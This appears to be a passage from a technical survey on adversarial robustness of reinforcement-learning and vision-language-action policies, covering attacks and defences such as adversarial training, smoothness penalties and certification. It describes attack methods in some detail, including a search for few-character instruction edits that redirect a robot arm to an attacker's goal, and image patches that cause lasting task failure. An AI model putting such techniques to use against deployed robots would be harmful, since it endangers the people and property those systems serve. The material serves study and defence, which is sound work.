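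*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on policies that receive camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. The attacker leaves the images unchanged and alters a few characters of the instruction once, before the episode starts. In one example, the instruction to put the bowl on the "staove" makes the arm put it on a plate instead of the stove. The altered text must not mention the attacker's goal, and the attack succeeds only if the final scene matches that goal and the original task has failed.

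Puthumanaillam and colleagues argue that an attacker can't find such a text by testing candidates on recorded images. The altered instruction changes the first movement, which changes the next image, and soon the robot is in situations that no recording contains. Their search therefore runs promising candidates through whole episodes. For every image in an episode, it also runs the same policy with an instruction that openly names the attacker's goal. It keeps the candidates whose movements are closest to the ones that instruction produces for the next round, and adds the new images to the data for scoring.

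They support this with a bound that works in the opposite direction to the one on lost value. The earlier bound gives a condition under which every attack must fail, and theirs gives one under which an attack must succeed. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the gap at step $k$ between what the robot does and what a controller that reaches the attacker's goal would do in the same state. After $K$ steps, the robot's state differs from that controller's by at most

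$$L_u \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \alpha^{K-1-k}\, \epsilon_k$$

$L_u$ measures how strongly actions affect the next state, and $\alpha$ measures how fast a difference between two states can grow in one step. If $\alpha = 1.1$ and the episode has 20 steps, a gap at the first step counts about six times as much as the same gap at the last. The bound assumes that small differences have limited effects, which is doubtful for a gripper. A gripper that closes slightly too early misses the bowl, and the two episodes have little in common from then on.

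In simulation, the search found a working text in more than 90% of the episodes for seven of nine policies. The successful texts differed from the original by about 3.4 characters on average. These rates cover only episodes in which the policy could already do both the original task and the attacker's task when told to. The attacker also searched on the same starting scene that the final test used, so the rates don't show how often one altered instruction would work in a scene the attacker hasn't seen. Text is easier to clean than an image. Replacing each instruction with the nearest one from a list of known tasks cut the attack's success rate against one policy from 95.1% to 7.4%.

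### Damage that outlasts the attack

When an attack stops, the robot has to continue from the state $s$ in which the attack left it. Its expected return from there is the normal value $V(s)$. A test that keeps the attack running until the end of the episode doesn't measure this value.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured this for OpenVLA-OFT, a policy of the same image-and-instruction type. Their attack is a visible patch of 50 by 50 pixels, pasted in a fixed place on the camera images. With the patch present throughout, success on a set of long household tasks fell from 91% to 9%. They then removed the patch partway through and let the same policy continue with clean images for its remaining steps.

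Three controls test whether any disturbance of similar size would have done the same. The first is a patch of random pixels. The other two have no patch and instead add errors to the robot's actions, as large as those the real patch caused. One picks a new random direction for each error, and the other keeps a single random direction for the whole episode. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot still completed the task. The robot acts in blocks of eight movements, and blocks are counted from when the patch first clearly affects its actions.

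| Patch removed after | Real patch | Errors in one direction | Errors in changing directions | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 blocks | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 1 block | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 blocks | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 blocks | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

Removing the patch after five blocks, or two seconds, saved only slightly more than a third of the episodes. The patch was fixed in advance and did not change in response to the robot's actions, so an attacker can cause lasting damage without planning during the episode.

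On a second set of tasks, the recovery rate after five blocks was 39.3% with the real patch and at least 85.4% with each control. An older policy, OpenVLA, recovered in 3.0% of episodes after the real patch and 42.4% after the random patch. That test had only 33 episodes, and the two policies share most of their network.

The controls rule out both the size of the errors and their persistence in one direction alone as the explanation. The particular direction could still matter, though Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Errors in a random direction are often harmless, as when an attack only makes a robot swing its arm, while the patch may have kept pushing towards the movements most harmful to the task.

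Some of the effects called "lasting" may also just be slow to undo. Every failed episode ended because the robot ran out of steps, and no object had left the workspace. With more steps, the robot might have completed the task in some of these episodes.

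## Training policies on adversarial examples

The calculation that attacks a classifier can also help to defend it. Adversarial training places a minimisation over the weights around the attacker's maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The training program perturbs each small batch of images by running PGD against the current weights. It keeps the original labels and updates the weights once to lower the loss on the perturbed images. It perturbs the next batch by running PGD against the updated weights. Mądry and colleagues trained their most robust classifiers this way.

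Adversarial training of an image classifier relies on a fixed dataset. The images don't depend on the network's predictions, and their correct labels are known from the start. In reinforcement learning, a policy's actions affect which observations it sees next, and it isn't given labels for the correct actions.

### A learner that collects its own data

Perturbing a robot's observations during training can make it fall, which ends the episode. The robot then mostly practises the start of its task and seldom reaches the rest.

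Attacks also change what a policy can infer from an observation. Suppose a car has to brake within 10 metres of a wall, and an attacker can shift its distance reading by 2 metres. A reading of 11 metres may mean a true distance of 9, so the car has to learn to brake at that reading too. This makes it safer under attack but slows it down when there is no attack.

The attack depends on the policy, which changes with every update. A DQN trains on stored experience, so it may reuse a perturbed frame thousands of steps after the attack generated it, when the perturbation no longer misleads the network. The attack's label is the action the policy itself prefers, which also changes during training and is often wrong early on.

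*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) avoids some of these problems by computing perturbations against a trained policy with frozen weights. A new policy then trains on a mixture of clean and perturbed observations. The attack is consistent from the start of training, but it doesn't target weaknesses that the new policy develops.

### Early results

Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained PPO policies, attacking either half of the steps or all of them. On Hopper, the policy trained with half its steps attacked scored 174 without any attack, compared with 3,168 for standard PPO. Under the strongest attack they tested, it scored 42, compared with 734 for standard PPO. The policy trained with every step attacked scored only 6 without any attack.

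The attack they used in training may partly explain this result. They minimised $V(\hat{s})$, which they acknowledge does not fit observation attacks. An ill-suited attack would explain why the policy did not become robust, but it is less clear why the policy could barely hop any more.

The collapse was probably avoidable, because when Zhang and colleagues again trained Hopper policies against a critic attack in 2021, the policy of median robustness among 21 scored 2,755 without an attack. Under the strongest attack it scored 291, less than half of the 636 scored by a policy trained with standard PPO. The training also made the Walker2d policy less robust. It clearly helped only on HalfCheetah, where the score under attack rose from −660 to 447.

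Adversarial training did no better on Atari. A DQN trained with half its frames perturbed scored 10 on Pong without an attack and −21, the lowest possible score, under PGD with a budget of one brightness level. Behzadan and Munir, who had proposed this kind of training, reached −5 under attack in their own tests. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes their perturbations as maximising the temporal-difference error, also called the Bellman error. Raising that error does not necessarily change the agent's action, so these frames may also have been poor training examples.

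Another approach is to fix the labels before robust training begins. According to Zhang and colleagues, Marc Fischer and colleagues did this in 2019 by treating a DQN's actions as labels and using a defence designed for classifiers to train a second network to copy them. The copy scored 18 on Pong under a four-step attack. On BankHeist, however, it scored only 239 without an attack, compared with 1,308 for a standard DQN.

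### Penalising changes in the action

The method that Zhang and colleagues proposed leaves the observations clean while the agent collects data. It adds a smoothness penalty to the training loss, which for PPO becomes

$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

The inner maximisation is the action-difference attack, so training lowers the quantity that this attack raises. Computing the penalty does not require knowing the correct action, and the agent still learns from unperturbed episodes. The penalty's weight $\kappa$ has to be moderate, because a policy that ignores its observations has a penalty of zero. In the 2021 experiments, the largest weight reduced the clean reward on Hopper to 1,436.

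For a DQN, the penalty at each state is

$$\max\Big\{ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*),\; -c \Big\}$$

The penalty stops falling once the preferred action $a^*$ leads every other action by a small margin $c$ for every observation the attacker can show. The label is again the network's own choice, so the penalty protects $a^*$ even when it is the wrong action. Ordinary Q-learning can still correct the mistake if the penalty is not too strong early in training. Zhang and colleagues increased the perturbation budget gradually during PPO training. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* keeps the weight of a similar penalty at zero for the first part of training and then raises it steadily.

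The inner maximisation is difficult because its gradient is zero at the clean observation. One of the two methods Zhang and colleagues used to solve it takes about ten gradient steps, with random noise added to each. This finds a perturbation that causes a large change in the policy, but not necessarily the largest, so training may miss worse perturbations.

The other is convex relaxation, which calculates an upper limit on how much the network's output can change. Suppose an input can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, two hidden units each copy it, and the output is the difference between them. The true output is always 0. The simplest method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2, because it tracks each unit's range separately and ignores that the two units always have the same value. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter method that takes a few times as long as running the network. Training then lowers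 the upper limit, and the true maximum change can't exceed it.

The table gives PPO rewards without an attack, followed by rewards under the strongest attack tested.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Half the steps attacked | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| Penalty, noisy gradient steps | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
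| Penalty, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The penalty helped in every task, and on Humanoid it also raised the clean reward. But the best Hopper policy still lost 60% of its reward under attack. Noisy gradient steps gave better results under attack than convex relaxation, although only relaxation gives an upper bound on the true maximum. This may be because a loose upper bound penalises changes that no attacker could cause.

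On Pong, DQNs trained with the penalty kept the perfect score of 21 under attack. On BankHeist, a standard DQN scored 56 under attack, while DQNs trained with the penalty scored 1,006 using PGD for the inner maximisation and 1,232 using convex relaxation.

### What a certificate guarantees

Convex relaxation can also show that no attack within the budget will change an action. For each alternative action $a$, it gives a number $u_a(s)$ such that

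$$Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*) \le u_a(s) \quad \text{for every } \hat{s} \in B(s)$$

If none of these numbers is above zero, the agent takes $a^*$ under any observation attack within the budget. Unlike a test, this action certificate covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Zhang and colleagues certified every action in the test episodes for the Pong agent trained with relaxation, so no such attack could have changed the score in those episodes. The certificate does not cover games that start differently.

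We can conclude much less about the return when only some actions are certified. In RoadRunner, relaxation certified only 47.5% of the actions. At any uncertified step, the agent might take a different action and enter a state that the test never reached. If an episode has 20 such steps with three possible actions at each, a tester would have to follow about 3.5 billion action sequences to find the worst one.

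An agent can also be robust without a certificate. The Pong agent trained with PGD kept its score of 21 under attack, although relaxation could not certify any of its actions. A certificate also doesn't show that an action is good, since an agent that always moves up would be certified at every step.

With continuous actions, the certificate only limits how far the action can move. Calculating how much reward that movement could lose requires knowledge of the environment's physics. Some newer work, including *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, aims to guarantee a minimum level of performance directly.

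### Why there may be no best policy

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. Such a policy may not exist when an attacker controls the observations. Zhang and colleagues prove this with their three-state environment, in which the attacker can make any state look like any other.

Action 2 earns a reward of 1 in state 1, and action 1 earns a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3. All other choices earn nothing. Action 1 keeps the agent in state 1 if it is already there, and otherwise moves it back and forth between states 2 and 3. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100.

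A policy that always takes action 1 is worth 0 in state 1 and 100 in the other two. A policy that tosses a coin at every step is worth 50 everywhere. A policy that was best in every state would have to be worth at least 50 in state 1 and 100 in states 2 and 3. To get 100 in states 2 and 3, it must take action 1 whatever it observes, because the attacker can show it anything. But then it also takes action 1 in state 1 and earns nothing there.

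A designer who knows where episodes start can still rank policies by their average value. If all three starting states are equally likely, always taking action 1 has an average value of 67, compared with 50 for tossing a coin.

The example also shows why randomising can help. If a deterministic policy takes different actions for different observations, the attacker can always show it the observation that leads to the wrong action. The other two deterministic policies each take a single action whatever they observe, and neither is worth 50 in every state. The coin-tossing policy also ignores its observations, so the attacker can't affect it.

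Memory can help an agent because the past limits what the true state can be. If a robot knows that it was on square 3 and has moved one square to the right, it must be on square 4, even if its sensor reads 5. Zhang and colleagues show that when the attacker's rule is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which its observations give only partial information about the true state. The best policies for such problems usually depend on earlier observations and actions.

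In a test on the small grid where an attacker had made an agent walk into traps repeatedly, a standard solver found a policy with eight memory states. This policy earned close to the full reward against the same attacker, but an attacker that adapted to it might have done more damage.

### Training against a learned adversary

A smoothness penalty makes the network less sensitive to its input, but it does not teach the policy to plan for false observations. Zhang and colleagues therefore alternated between training the policy and training a learned adversary, both with PPO. They held the adversary's weights fixed while the policy learned to increase its reward under attack, then held the policy's weights fixed while the adversary learned to reduce that reward.

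They also tried policies with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that carries information from one step to the next. The table gives the lowest average reward under six kinds of attack, which together included hundreds of adversaries.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| Memory only | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
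| Smoothness penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| Learned adversary | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| Learned adversary and memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| All three | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Memory alone did little, but it helped in all four tasks when the policy also trained against an adversary. On Ant, which has 111 inputs, the penalty mattered far more than training against the adversary. Small changes in the network's response may add up across so many inputs and do more harm than any weakness in the policy's plan.

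These scores depended on which attacks existed at the time. Sun and colleagues later applied their split attack, with its planner and targeted step, to Ant policies trained in these ways. The attack lowered the score of the policy with the smoothness penalty from 4,292 to −1,296, and the score of the policy with all three defences from 5,359 to 220. The budget was the same as before, so the earlier tests had greatly overstated how robust both policies were.

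Sun and colleagues then used the split attack as the adversary in training. Their Ant policy scored 5,469 without an attack and 2,986 under the split attack. On Hopper, this training seems to have protected best against the attack it used. The policy scored 2,521 under the split attack but 1,529 under a directly trained adversary. The older Hopper policy, which had trained against a direct adversary, was weaker against the split attack, scoring 1,232 compared with 1,772 under the direct adversary.

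### Tests with thousands of attackers

A learned adversary has settings, such as its learning rate, and choosing them poorly can make a weak policy look robust. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, attacked six kinds of defended policy with 432 versions of the split attack that differed only in their settings. Few of the most damaging 5% of versions against one defence were also among the most damaging 5% against another. A tester who tunes an attack on one policy and reuses it on a second may therefore overestimate the second policy's robustness.

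Their main tests used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, while earlier work typically used between 30 and about 200. They also report that the original code for the smoothness penalty implements the noisy gradient steps incorrectly and that later projects copied the error. Some published results may therefore not reflect the method as its inventors described it.

Their own training method, Advis, estimates the return under attack from ordinary episodes. It first uses convex relaxation to find the lowest probability an attacker could give each good action and the highest for each bad one. It then reweights the episodes as if the policy had these probabilities. Suppose the agent takes a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and an attacker could change these to 0.4 and 0.6. An episode with two good actions gets a weight of $(0.4/0.8)^2 = 0.25$, and one with two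 bad actions gets $(0.6/0.2)^2 = 9$. Over hundreds of steps, such weights would become tiny or enormous, so Advis uses short stretches of each episode and raises the budget gradually. The estimate is also approximate, because the worst perturbation for one action may differ from the worst for another.

In a second paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) adjust the weight of the penalty automatically. The designer chooses how much of the return an attack may remove, for example 20%. The weight rises while the estimated loss of return is above this limit and falls when it is below.

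The next table combines results from the two papers. They share attackers and several results, so they are not independent evidence. The table gives the lowest reward under any of the attacks. Radial, a method from 2021, trains PPO on the same pessimistic probabilities as Advis but treats each step separately. WocaR-RL, from 2022, trains an extra critic to estimate action values under continued attack.

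| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| Smoothness penalty, self-adjusting | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| Radial and penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| Radial and penalty, self-adjusting | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL and penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| Direct learned adversary | 343 | 869 | 222 |
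| Split learned adversary | 1,934 | 615 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |

The first paper ranks Advis highest in all three tasks, but it tests WocaR-RL without the smoothness penalty that the original method includes. With a penalty, WocaR-RL beats Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The adversary-trained policies also lack the memory and penalty that helped them in 2021, so their low scores do not show how well the full method performs.

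No method performs best in every setting, but adding the smoothness penalty improves results most consistently. Andam and colleagues explain this with bounds on the lost return that all contain the penalty. They also correct the constant in the 2020 bound, which raises the earlier figure of 19,802 to 20,000. The bound is therefore still too loose to predict how much reward a policy will keep.

The ranking also depends on how a tester summarises the attack results. On Walker2d, Advis did better than the smoothness penalty when Andam and colleagues averaged over the most damaging 2% of attackers or fewer, but worse when they averaged over a larger share. In both papers, they chose each method's settings partly by its results against these attackers, so the scores may somewhat overstate how well the methods would do against new attackers.

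Agents could still be vulnerable to attacks outside this set. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites work in which robustly trained agents remained vulnerable to perturbations chosen independently of their policy and to perturbations correlated across time steps.

### Robust policies or uninformative gradients?

Some of this apparent robustness could come from gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three forms of it in classifiers: gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that vary at random, and gradients that are far too small or too large. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applies five checks for it. Attacks with many steps should do more damage than attacks with one, and attacks with access to the network should do more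 than attacks without it. A larger budget should do more damage, and an unlimited one should always succeed. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed.

These checks are harder to interpret for a policy. The Ant policy with the smoothness penalty earned a reward of 4,662 under the action-difference attack, but 2,511 under a directly trained adversary, which uses no gradients from the policy. For a classifier, such a gap would be a warning sign that the gradients are uninformative. But the learned adversary also plans ahead and tries to lower the return, so it could reduce the reward more even if the gradients were perfectly informative.

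The split attack helps separate these explanations because its targeted step uses the policy's gradients. It lowered the same Ant policy's score to −1,296, so the gradients were informative enough for an attack to do great damage once a planner had chosen the target. The earlier attacks therefore probably failed because of their objectives. Masking also cannot explain the fully certified results on Pong, since a certificate does not depend on whether an attacker's search succeeds.

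Masking could still affect other policies. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning produces models with smaller input gradients and less stable gradient directions than supervised learning does, which makes standard PGD less effective. The paper presents this as a security benefit but also notes that attackers could respond with restarts, other losses or substitute models. Sun and colleagues' small comparison of a Pong DQN with a classifier had suggested the opposite. Neither result concerns robustly trained policies, for which the evidence on masking is still indirect.
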